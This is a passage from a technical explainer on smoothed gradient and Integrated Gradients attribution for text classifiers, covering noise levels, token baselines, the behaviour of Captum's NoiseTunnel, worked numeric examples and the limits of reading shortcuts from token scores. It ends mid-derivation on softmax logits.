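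A run with 50 samples typically misses 0.159 by about 0.05, so one run might return 0.12 and the next 0.20. With 5,000 samples, the typical error is about 0.005. The error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it requires four times as many. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a bound of this form for any score with a bounded gradient. The number of input entries affects their bound only through a logarithm.

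Even with infinitely many samples, the result stays at 0.159. This is neither the gradient at the input, which is 0, nor the Integrated Gradients attribution, which is 1 for a baseline of 0. It is also specific to σ = 1. Suppose the score has a second input with a constant slope of 0.1, so that it is f(x₁) + 0.1 × x₂, and x₁ is still 2:

| Noise level σ | Smoothed gradient for x₁ | Smoothed gradient for x₂ |
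| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.0000003 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.1 |

x₂ appears more important than x₁ at low noise levels, but less important at high ones. Each row correctly describes the blurred score at its own noise level.

The first row also shows that smoothing alone does not fix saturation. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes SmoothGrad as a response to both saturation and fluctuation, but it helps with saturation only when the noise is strong enough to reach a region where the score still changes. Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad also generally lacks completeness, so its attributions need not sum to a difference in scores.

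*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) uses frequencies to explain why the result depends on the noise level. Any reasonable score can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves. Taking a gradient amplifies each wave in proportion to its frequency, which is why a sine term with a height of 0.01 could dominate the invented example. Averaging over noisy inputs suppresses fast waves the most. Together, the two operations form a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies and weakens the rest. For the wave sin(kx) and noise level σ, the combined factor is k × e^(−k²σ²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ. Changing the noise level therefore changes which frequencies in the classifier's score the attribution map emphasises.

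Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, for a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, maps made at different noise levels can contradict each other. They warn that users may be tempted to adjust the settings until the map shows what they expect. They suggest choosing the level at which the filter best matches the classifier's mix of frequencies, or combining maps from several levels. Matching the filter to the classifier makes the choice less arbitrary, but the resulting level is optimal only in that it extracts the most information about the classifier, whether or not that information is relevant to a person.

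### A straight line fitted to the model's outputs

Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad is equivalent to a method that uses no gradients at all. Draw noisy copies of the input, run the classifier on each, and fit the linear function that best predicts the scores from the noisy inputs. On average over the noise, the fitted weights are exactly the SmoothGrad values. For independent noise with standard deviation σ, both equal

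cov(aᵢ, S(a)) / σ²

Here a is a noisy copy of the input, and cov is the covariance, which measures how much the i-th entry of a and the score vary together. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which expresses an average slope as a covariance for Gaussian variables.

For the saturating function at 2 with σ = 1, a scatter plot of scores against noisy inputs has most of its points on the flat part and a tail that drops away below 1. The best straight line through them has a slope of 0.159. A regression line can summarise the data badly. For example, if the score falls equally in both directions from the input, the line is flat and the feature receives an attribution of 0, however much it affects the score.

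The gradient-free method is C-LIME, Agarwal and colleagues' simplified form of LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to continuous inputs and, unlike LIME, doesn't weight samples by distance, group values into bins or favor few nonzero weights. For text, LIME usually deletes or masks whole words, so the theorem is no reason to expect SmoothGrad and LIME to agree on a film review.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small networks with 10 nodes per hidden layer and at most 15 input features, trained on artificial data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The two methods gave nearly the same explanations with about 100 samples, far fewer than the proven bounds require. The explanations converged more slowly with stronger noise and for a less accurate model. A text classifier has thousands of input entries, so it may need more than 100 samples.

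*On the Infidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* defines infidelity as a measure of how badly a map predicts the change in score when the input is randomly perturbed. For perturbations that move the input towards a baseline with a little Gaussian noise added, the map with the lowest infidelity resembles a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. This is some support for combining the two methods, but only for a user who wants to predict the effects of such perturbations.

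### Noisy copies outside the valid range

A blurred classifier includes the original classifier's behaviour on inputs that could never occur, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and can push pixels beyond their minimum or maximum value. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 50 samples and the standard noise level of 20%. Noise pushed some values out of range in every photograph, and 12.62% of all pixel values were affected. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the same share of values in each new sample will be out of range.

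AdaptGrad, an alternative to SmoothGrad, gives each input value its own noise level. At the recommended setting, the noise level is the value's distance to the nearer end of the valid range divided by about 2.24, which keeps at least 95% of the noisy values inside the range. A mid-grey pixel gets a noise level of about 22% of the range, and a pure black or white pixel gets no noise.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues report that AdaptGrad produces cleaner maps with more detail. It also scored higher on sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map is. On VGG16, a standard image classifier, sparseness was 0.542 for raw gradients, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. But a concentrated map isn't necessarily faithful, and they acknowledge that their measures assess explanations only indirectly. AdaptGrad also uses weaker noise than SmoothGrad for most pixel values, so we can't tell from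 this comparison how much of the improvement comes from keeping noisy inputs within the valid pixel range. They concede that weaker noise may leave more of the original fluctuation in the map. Token embeddings have no fixed limits like those of pixels, so AdaptGrad does not transfer directly to text.

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, raises a further problem. Existing theory assumes that noise changes the size of the gradient at each location separately. But in attention layers, which models such as BERT use to combine information from different tokens, noise can also move the peaks in the map. Averaging such maps would blur the peaks as well as remove noise.

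*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids random noise by replacing a network's hard on-off switching with a softer version that has an exact formula, so a single computation takes the place of many noisy ones. The softer version still changes the function being explained. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with other methods that make a map look better by explaining a smooth substitute for the model.

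### What "stable" can mean

People often call smoothed maps more stable, which can mean that a map is repeatable, robust or faithful. A repeatable map comes out the same when the method is run again with different random noise. Raw gradients are already repeatable because they involve no randomness. SmoothGrad's noise introduces variation between runs, which averaging over enough samples removes. Fifty samples may be too few if the exact values matter. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that maps from 50 and 800 samples could look alike while their pixel values differed considerably.

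A robust map changes little when the input changes little. Averaging does secure this, and stronger noise secures more of it. The raw gradient of the saturating function is 1 at the input 0.99 and 0 at 1.01, while the smoothed gradients with σ = 1 are 0.504 and 0.496. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the distance between two SmoothGrad maps is at most the distance between the inputs times G/(2σ), where G is the largest possible size of the gradient. (Their constant is too small when the gradient can change sign. For the score |x|, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at 0, but the bound allows only 0.5/σ. Doubling the constant repairs the bound.)

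Smoothed gradients can be robust and repeatable without being faithful to the original model. With σ = 100, the saturating function has smoothed gradients of 0.504 at input 0 and 0.496 at input 2. These values are robust, and repeatable with enough samples, but they no longer distinguish an input where the score is rising from one where it is flat.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier with a robust version, trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The ordinary network had 76% accuracy on ImageNet and the robust one had 56%, and their raw gradient maps looked very different. As the number of samples rose to 800, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map became more similar to the robust network's raw gradient map, by a factor of up to about 1.4 on average. Some of this increase is expected,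 because removing random speckle from one map can reveal structure it shares with another. Still, someone who saw only the smoothed map could mistake it for an explanation of the robust network.

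## Computing smoothed Integrated Gradients for tokens

Smoothed Integrated Gradients averages Integrated Gradients maps, rather than plain gradients, over noisy copies of the input. Applying this to text requires some extra decisions, because the noise, the baseline and the path are all in embedding space, while a reader wants one number per word.

### The procedure step by step

1. Pick the class to explain, and decide whether the score S is its logit or its probability.
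2. Look up the embeddings x of the text, and choose baseline embeddings x′ of the same shape.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x.
4. Compute Integrated Gradients from x′ to the noisy embeddings, using m steps.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh noise until there are n maps, and average them entry by entry.
6. Reduce each token's vector of attributions to a single score, usually by adding the numbers up.
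7. Merge the scores of word pieces that belong to the same word, usually also by adding them up.

With m = 50 and n = 50, one text takes 2,500 gradient evaluations, compared with 50 for either technique alone and one for a sensitivity map. Explaining 1,000 reviews takes 2.5 million. A faster variant draws a random position on the line along with each noise vector and computes the gradient only there. The long-run average is the same, but each sample is less informative. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, includes a similar method, GradientShap, which approximates Integrated Gradients by averaging gradients over noisy inputs and randomly drawn baselines.

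### Three tokens worked by hand

Suppose a text has three tokens, each embedding has only two numbers, and the logit for "positive" is the sum of all six numbers. The baseline is zero everywhere. (A real tokenizer would split "8/10" into pieces.) Without any noise, the results are:

| Token | Embedding | Logit attribution | Probability attribution | Length of the logit's gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
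| dull | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.083 | 1.41 |
| plot | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.017 | 1.41 |
| 8/10 | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 0.497 | 1.41 |

The logit's gradient is 1 in every coordinate at every point, so each coordinate's attribution equals its value. The token "8/10" has coordinates 2 and 1, so its attribution is 3. The three tokens' attributions sum to 2.6, which is the text's logit minus the baseline's logit of 0. Along the same path, the probability rises by 0.431, from 0.5 to 0.931, an average of 0.166 per unit of logit. Each token's probability attribution is therefore 0.166 times its logit attribution.

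The gradient has the same length for every token, √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. A map that coloured tokens by gradient length would therefore give "plot" and the rating the same colour, although the rating contributes more than the whole logit and "plot" contributes almost nothing.

Logit and probability attributions are proportional here only because the logit is a plain sum. In general, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Explaining the probability therefore gives most weight to the part of the path where the classifier is undecided. With a neutral baseline, that is often the part furthest from the real text.

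Attributions for a probability have the advantage of a readable unit. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) explained the predicted probability that a Wikipedia comment is toxic. They used 50 steps and summed each token's attribution vector. The word "gay" had an average attribution of 0.272 on the test set, so on average it accounted for about 27 percentage points of predicted toxicity relative to their baseline. The average over the whole vocabulary was −0.002.

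### Choosing a baseline for tokens

Captum uses the all-zero baseline by default. The main alternative is to put the embedding of one special token at every position. Two common choices in Captum's documentation are the padding token, which fills up short texts to a standard length, and the unknown token, which replaces words outside the vocabulary. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) lists zero and the mask token as baselines. The mask token hides words that BERT has to guess during its original training.

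None of the zero, padding or mask embeddings reliably represents the absence of a word. No token has the zero embedding. Classifiers normally ignore padding, so training is unlikely to make them treat a padding embedding as blank. A mask token indicates a hidden word, not a missing one.

Running the classifier on the baseline is a quick way to check it. Liu and Avci describe a good baseline as one whose prediction is uncertain, which for two classes means a probability of 50% and a logit of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, which agrees with this if the score is a logit but not if it is a probability, since a probability near zero is a confident prediction of the other class. If a text made only of padding tokens is scored as 90% positive, the map shows how the review differs from that 90%, which few readers would guess from the colours.

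BERT also adds markers at the start and end of a text. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for another attribution library, keeps these markers in the baseline and replaces the ordinary words with padding. The markers then get an attribution of exactly 0, so the whole difference in the classifier's score is attributed to the words. The tutorial also keeps unknown tokens in the baseline, so any word outside the vocabulary gets an attribution of 0 even if the classifier responds to the unknown token.

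### Where the noise enters

Adding noise to the input moves the end of the integration path. Noise can also move the start of the path, and it can enter the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the Integrated Gradients formula. These choices determine the sum of the attributions.

Let Gᵢ(a → b) be the average gradient with respect to entry i along the straight line from a to b. Let ε be one noise vector, and let S_σ be the blurred score, which is the average of S over noisy copies.

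| Version | Attribution to entry i for one noise vector | Total after averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input noise | (xᵢ + εᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Gᵢ(x′ → x + ε) | S_σ(x) − S(x′) |
| Shared noise | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Gᵢ(x′ + ε → x + ε) | S_σ(x) − S_σ(x′) |
| Clean multiplier | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Gᵢ(x′ → x + ε) | in general, no difference between two scores |

In the input-noise version, used in the numbered steps, each map is an ordinary Integrated Gradients map of a noisy text. By completeness, its attributions sum to S(x + ε) − S(x′). The attributions in the averaged map therefore sum to the mean score of the noisy texts minus the score of the clean baseline.

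The shared-noise version shifts both ends of the path by the same ε, so their difference is still x − x′. The attributions in each map sum to S(x + ε) − S(x′ + ε). At every point on the original line, averaging the gradients over ε gives the gradient of the blurred score. The averaged map is therefore exactly Integrated Gradients applied to the blurred classifier, and it satisfies completeness because its attributions sum to the blurred score at x minus the blurred score at x′.

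The clean-multiplier version follows the path from x′ to x + ε but multiplies by only x − x′. The sum of each map's attributions therefore omits Σᵢ εᵢ × Gᵢ. If the gradient is constant, this term averages to zero because the noise does. Otherwise, the gradient depends on how the noise moves the path, so the two can be correlated, and completeness is lost.

All three versions give different results for the probability in the three-token example. With noise of 0.5 per coordinate and an unlimited number of samples, the attributions are:

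| Version | dull | plot | 8/10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | −0.083 | 0.017 | 0.497 | 0.431 |
| Input noise | −0.101 | 0.000 | 0.490 | 0.390 |
| Shared noise | −0.075 | 0.015 | 0.450 | 0.390 |
| Clean multiplier | −0.085 | 0.017 | 0.507 | 0.439 |

Noise lowers the average probability of the text from 93.1% to 89.0%, because the probability has more room to fall than to rise. The baseline stays at 50% on average, so the input-noise and shared-noise totals are both 0.390. The clean-multiplier total is 0.439, which matches neither 0.390 nor the difference without noise, 0.431.

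The input-noise version has a less obvious defect. Every token scores about 0.017 lower than with the clean multiplier, whatever its embedding. This shift comes from the correlation between noise and gradient, and taking more samples doesn't remove it. It happens to cancel the score of "plot". It also affects tokens identical to their baseline, so the start and end markers in the Seldon tutorial would no longer score exactly 0.

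The logit is linear, so its scores have no such shift, but they do have random error. In one noisy copy, a token's score is off by the sum of two noise values, which has a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging 50 copies reduces this to 0.71/√50 = 0.1, which is as large as the score of "plot", so about one run in six would give "plot" a negative score. The other two versions return −0.5, 0.1 and 3.0 exactly, even with one sample, because the gradient is constant and their multiplier contains no noise. Using each noise vector twice, once with its sign reversed, would also cancel the error here, and would reduce it for any score that is close to linear.

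The shared-noise version is the easiest to defend, since it gives a complete set of attributions for a well-defined function, the blurred classifier.

### What Captum computes

*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021) presents NoiseTunnel, a component that applies SmoothGrad to most of the library's attribution methods. According to its source code, Captum adds noise to the input but not to the baseline. Its Integrated Gradients code then multiplies the gradients by the noisy input minus the baseline, so the combination is the input-noise version by default.

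An option turns off the multiplication, and a user who then multiplies by the clean difference gets the clean-multiplier version, perhaps without noticing. NoiseTunnel has no setting for shared noise, but a short loop can add the same noise to the input and the baseline, call Integrated Gradients on the pair, and average the maps.

NoiseTunnel defaults to 5 samples and a noise level of 1.0. In the three-token example, these settings would leave an error of about 0.63 per token in the logit attributions, which is larger than the magnitude of the score for "dull". The noise level also needs to suit the model. In the 768 dimensions of a BERT embedding, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about 28. If an embedding's coordinates are typically around 0.05, its length is about 1.4, so the noise would be about 20 times as long. Embeddings have no fixed range to take a percentage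 of, but the noise level can be set as a fraction of the spread of the embedding coordinates across the vocabulary. Trying several fractions shows how much the map changes.

NoiseTunnel can also return the completeness gap, the usual check on the number of steps. It calculates this gap by comparing the attributions with the scores of the noisy copies, so a small gap shows that there were enough steps but not that the map adds up to the score of the clean text. According to the documentation, NoiseTunnel returns one average gap per text, but the code returns a separate gap for each noisy copy.

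Text models usually take token IDs, which are positions in the vocabulary list. Captum's FAQ notes that gradients can't be computed with respect to these IDs, and recommends either replacing the embedding layer or using LayerIntegratedGradients. LayerIntegratedGradients accepts the IDs and looks up the embeddings itself, so wrapping it in NoiseTunnel would add the noise to the IDs. An ID of 2000.7 corresponds to no token, and rounding it to 2001 could select an unrelated word. For smoothing, users should instead compute the embeddings first and pass them to plain Integrated Gradients. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* describes this approach for film reviews, but without noise.

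### From a vector to one score

Seldon, Liu and Avci, and Nguyen and colleagues all add up the entries of a token's attribution vector. The sum is signed and preserves completeness. For unsmoothed Integrated Gradients, it equals the dot product of the token's average gradient and the difference between the token's embedding and its baseline.

For a plain gradient, summing the entries gives a different result from taking the dot product with the embedding. In the three-token example, the entries add up to 2 for every token, while the dot products are −0.5, 0.1 and 3.0. The sum describes what happens when all coordinates of an embedding rise by the same amount, which is rarely a change of interest.

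Some maps use the length of the attribution vector instead. The L1 length is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the L2 length is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Token | Attribution vector | Sum | L1 length | L2 length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dull | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| plot | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 8/10 | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.24 |

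Lengths are never negative, so a reader can't tell that "dull" lowered the score. Lengths also count entries that cancel each other. A token with the attribution vector (3, −3) has no net effect on the score relative to the baseline, but its L1 length is 6, twice that of the rating.

Lengths also depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes of the embedding space by 45 degrees and adjust the classifier to match, every prediction stays the same. The embedding of "dull" becomes (−0.35, 1.06), the gradient becomes (1.41, 0), and the attribution vector becomes (−0.5, 0). The sum is still −0.5, but the L1 length falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

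If a user wants lengths anyway, the attribution vectors should be averaged before taking the length. In the input-noise version with noise of 0.5, the logit attributions of "plot" in one copy are (0.1 + ε₁, ε₂). Averaging these vectors over many copies gives (0.1, 0), with a length of 0.1. Taking the length in each copy and then averaging gives 0.63, because the noise adds length on average instead of canceling. Using more copies makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The same procedure gives "dull" a score of 1.24, so "plot" would appear about half as important as "dull" instead of less than a tenth.

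Two of NoiseTunnel's other settings also keep the noise. One averages the squares of the attributions, and the other, VarGrad, returns their variance. In this example, the variance would be 0.25 for every coordinate of every token, so VarGrad would not show which token mattered.

Scores for word pieces also have to be combined. Suppose a tokenizer splits "8/10" into "8", "/" and "10", with scores of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.9. Adding them gives 3.0 and preserves the total. Using their mean (1.0) or maximum (2.0) would make the rating look weaker because the tokenizer split it.

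### Points between the words

The points between a token's embedding and the baseline generally don't match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary, and the added noise shifts them in random directions. Gradients at these points may be a poor guide to how the classifier processes real tokens.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path closer to real words. Starting from the token's embedding, their algorithm searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word. Where the anchor's coordinates lie outside the range between the token and the baseline, the algorithm replaces each with a value slightly closer to the baseline than the token's own. The adjusted anchor is the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor word. The Greedy variant picks the neighbour that needs the smallest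 adjustment, while MaxCount picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

Each coordinate moves in only one direction along the path, so completeness still holds for the exact integral. In practice, the method sums gradients at a limited number of points. Neighbouring words on the path can be far apart, which makes the sum a rougher approximation than one using closely spaced points on a line.

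Sanyal and Ren measured how far a path strays by averaging the distance from its points to the nearest word embedding. For BERT on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the distance was 0.302 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, 0.249 for Greedy and 0.173 for MaxCount. When they removed the 20% of words that each method ranked highest, the predicted probability fell by an average of 0.237 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, 0.292 for Greedy and 0.272 for MaxCount.

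They report that their method did better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, where both variants reduced the distance to real words from 0.708 to less than 0.49 but did worse than ordinary Integrated Gradients on all three tests. Staying closer to real words is evidently not enough to improve an attribution map. Adding SmoothGrad noise to such a path would also undo part of what the search achieved.

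Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, give up the path altogether. Their method, SmoothTaylor, draws noisy points z = x + ε around the input and averages

(xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∂S(z) / ∂xᵢ

This is the linear part of a Taylor approximation of S(x) from the point z. It needs no fixed baseline, and weak noise keeps all the points close to the real input. Goh and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They found the resulting maps less noisy than those from Integrated Gradients and better at identifying regions whose replacement lowers the score.

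However, SmoothTaylor divides up a different quantity. Its multiplier is −εᵢ, so by Stein's lemma the average approaches −σ² times the mean second derivative of the score with respect to xᵢ. The logit in the three-token example has no curvature, so "dull", "plot" and "8/10" would all have an expected attribution of 0. Goh and colleagues derive the method for points where the score is nearly the same as at the input, which leaves almost no difference to explain. SmoothTaylor is therefore a poor substitute for a baseline when the goal is to find how much a rating contributed.

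A simpler response is to limit the noise. *Noiser* (2025) argues that changes to embeddings can push a text outside the range of inputs a model handles normally, and it looks for noise levels that preserve the original prediction. Users of smoothed Integrated Gradients can apply the same check by counting how many noisy copies keep the original predicted label. Label changes make the noise level suspect, though copies that keep the label may still be unlike anything in the training data.

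### Evidence from text models

There is little direct evidence on whether smoothing Integrated Gradients helps with text. *Add optional NoiseTunnel smoothing wrapper*, a GitHub feature request for an attribution library, says that smoothing techniques "are largely ignored for NLP applications". The closest published comparisons mostly test SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients separately.

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, built a test in which the important sentence is known in advance. A classifier decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and a good attribution method should give its highest score to the sentence with the answer. They ran SmoothGrad with 5 samples and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. The results on passages from Wikipedia, with token scores added up within each sentence, were:

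| Method | RoBERTa classifier | ALBERT question-answering model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 74.7% | 91.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 61.0% | 91.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Random order | 24.6% | 25.4% |

SmoothGrad made no real difference for one model and did considerably worse than the plain gradient for the other. Rychener and colleagues suggest that adding up scores over embedding dimensions and whole sentences already removes much of the noise. That may explain the lack of improvement, but not a loss of almost 14 percentage points. Five samples may have been too few. The test is also at the sentence level, so it provides little evidence about how well the method finds a single word such as "never".

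Nguyen and colleagues got a different ranking. They used attributions to choose three tokens per prompt, then used those tokens to build a correction to the internal activations of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. Average accuracy over three tasks was 59.8% with Integrated Gradients, 58.2% with SmoothGrad, 55.4% with plain gradients and 52.8% with random tokens. Both techniques improved on plain gradients, but the experiment measured how useful the chosen tokens were for steering a model that generates text, not how accurately the scores described a classifier.

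Sanyal and Ren's experiments come closest to testing Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, because they include GradShap, which Captum calls GradientShap. Removing the top 20% of words lowered the predicted probability less with GradShap than with ordinary Integrated Gradients in six of the nine settings, and more in the other three, including BERT on IMDB (0.190 against 0.107). Besides adding noise, GradShap samples its baselines and path differently, so these results can't isolate the effect of the noise.

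## What a token's score does and does not imply

Suppose that the maps for a sentiment classifier keep colouring ratings such as "7/10". To conclude that the classifier relies on a shortcut, a developer needs four premises:

1. The map reflects the model.
2. Changing a token with a high score would change the prediction.
3. The pattern holds across inputs.
4. The pattern is irrelevant to the task.

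Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. For the first, a developer can test whether maps follow the model, for example by altering the model and checking that its maps change. The third needs many texts, chosen before anyone has seen their maps, because a developer who looks for coloured ratings will probably find some.

The third premise also concerns one trained model. *Signal or noise*, a study of classifiers for electrocardiograms, compared maps from networks that differed only in their random training seed and found an average correlation of just 0.52. The study cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect more agreement, but that axiom covers only networks that give identical scores on every input. Equally accurate networks can use different patterns, so one may rely on a shortcut that another doesn't use.

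The fourth premise is about the task, and an attribution map can't establish it. A high score doesn't show that a feature correlates with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the label but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose the number of superlatives in a review equals the writer's enthusiasm plus their wordiness, a second feature measures wordiness alone, and wordiness is unrelated to enthusiasm. A model can recover enthusiasm exactly by subtracting the second feature from the first. If the features are 3 and 2, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives them scores of 3 and −2. Someone who took the second feature for a shortcut because of its score, and removed it, would make the classifier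 worse.

That leaves the second premise, which small examples are enough to test.

### Different classifiers, same map

Let x₁ and x₂ be two cues in a text, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

In the score min(1, x₁ + x₂), the cues are redundant. A review might contain both "7/10" and "outstanding", either of which is enough for the full score. In x₁ · x₂, both cues are needed, as when "not" and "good" together make a review negative. The third function in the table is a saturating version of the product.

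| Score | Gradient at the input | Integrated Gradients | Score after deleting one cue | Score after deleting both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ · x₂ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, 4 · x₁ · x₂) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

On the line from baseline to input, both cues equal α. With the redundant cues, each cue's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. With the product, each cue's gradient equals the other cue's value, α, which also averages 0.5. The two maps are therefore identical, but deleting one cue leaves the score unchanged with the redundant cues and reduces it to zero with the product.

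Any method that satisfies symmetry and completeness, including Shapley-Shubik, returns (0.5, 0.5) for all three functions. The cues are interchangeable in each function, so symmetry requires equal attributions, and completeness requires them to add up to 1. Choosing a better path therefore would not help tell the functions apart.

The plain gradient distinguishes the first two functions, but only by luck. It is (0, 0) for both the saturating product and the redundant cues, although deleting either cue from the product reduces the output to zero.

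Smoothing also preserves the tie. The shared-noise version of smoothed Integrated Gradients returns exactly (0.5, 0.5) for the first two functions at every noise level. Smoothing doesn't change the average of the product at either end of the path, and it lowers the average of min(1, x₁ + x₂) by the same amount at both ends, so the difference is still 1. The input-noise version with σ = 0.5 gives 0.487 to each redundant cue and 0.5 to each partner cue, a gap too small to notice in a coloured text.

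### When a score does predict an edit

When tokens don't interact, the second premise holds for the score, though not always for the label. If S(x) is a sum of separate functions s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + …, Integrated Gradients gives token i exactly sᵢ(xᵢ) − sᵢ(x′ᵢ), which is how much the score falls when the baseline embedding replaces the token. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that interactions also limit what attributions from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, can mean. BERT's attention layers combine tokens, so interactions are normal for text.

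Even without interactions between tokens, removing a high-scoring token may not change the predicted label. If a review has a logit of 5 and its rating accounts for 3 of that, removing the rating leaves a logit of 2, which is still an 88% probability of positive.

A developer may also care about a different edit, such as changing "7/10" to "4/10", and can use the edited review as the baseline. If both versions have the same number of tokens, every unchanged token gets 0 and the rating gets the entire change in the score. But running the classifier on both reviews gives the same total without any gradients. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical models, proves an upper limit on the error when the baseline is only close to the edited input. The limit is proportional to the distance between the two, provided that gradients are bounded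 and don't change too quickly. A closer baseline therefore has a lower limit on its error, but doesn't necessarily give a better map for a given text.

A nonzero exact attribution supports the weaker conclusion that the score depends on that token's embedding somewhere, because sensitivity (b) gives 0 to any feature the score never depends on. That dependence may occur only at points between word embeddings, which correspond to no real text. An attribution of 0 doesn't show that the score is independent of the token, since a feature that matches its baseline also gets 0.

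### Patterns that no single token carries

Integrated Gradients uses the gradient of the score only along the line between the baseline and the input. Two classifiers that agree on and immediately around this line produce the same map for that text, however much they differ elsewhere. Smoothing also samples gradients near the line, but a reordered or shortened version of the text usually lies far outside the sampled region.

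A map also shows where the input matters, but not which property of it the model uses. *Signal or noise* gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in an electrocardiogram, where the network might be using its height, shape or timing. Maps of text leave similar ambiguities.

A token's score does not show whether the classifier used word order. One classifier might respond to "not" directly before "good", and another to the two words anywhere in the text. Both classifiers' maps would colour "not" and "good" in a review that says "not good". BERT encodes order by adding a position vector to each token embedding, and if the baseline keeps these vectors, position gets an attribution of exactly 0. The position vectors could also be varied and given their own scores, but this would require deciding how to represent a word without a position.

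Overlap between sentences is even harder to identify from token scores, because it is a relation between words. Suppose an inference classifier predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. Given "The lawyer thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the lawyer", its map would highlight the three content words in both sentences. A classifier that used who thanked whom would need the same words. If each match between sentences adds a product to the score, the two matching words each get half the credit, as in the partner-cue example, and the map doesn't show that they are connected. Some methods score pairs of tokens, but a 40-token text has 780 pairs to examine.

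A map can show the effect of text length, but it is easy to miss because it is spread across all the tokens. Suppose each token adds 0.1 to the score, whatever the token is, and the classifier treats the baseline as an empty text. In a review of 30 tokens, length then contributes 0.1 at every token, or 3 in total. A rating worth 1 would be the darkest spot in the text, although length contributed three times as much. If the baseline instead consists of 30 mask tokens, length is the same at both ends of the path, so it receives no attribution and its effect is part of the baseline's score.

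An attribution map scores only the tokens in the text, so it can miss a classifier's reliance on the absence of a word. Suppose the score for "entailment" is 1 minus the number of times "not" occurs. A text without "not" scores 1, and so does a baseline without it, so every attribution is 0 even though the classifier relies on the absence of "not". If the baseline instead had "not" where the text has "now", the word "now" would get an attribution of 1, and readers would need to see the baseline to understand why.

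The last case is a token that is good evidence in one text and a shortcut in another. "The man has no guitar" contradicts "The man is holding a guitar" because of the word "no", but "There are no other people on the stage" follows from "The man is alone on the stage". One classifier might treat "no" as a sign of contradiction regardless of the premise, while another compares the sentences. Maps for both would rightly highlight "no" in the first example. The classifiers treat the second example differently, but if the one that ignores the premise gets the label wrong, the mistake is visible without a map. A map is more useful when other words outweigh the shortcut and the label is correct. It may then show "no" raising the score for contradiction where it shouldn't, which can't be seen from an accuracy figure.

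### Logits with a shared hidden term

So far the score has been a given, but for a classifier with one logit per class, the individual logits are partly arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, explain why. Write fᵢ(x) for the logit of class i. The softmax function gives that class the probability

pᵢ(x) = e^(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x))

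Now add the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(g(x)), which cancels:

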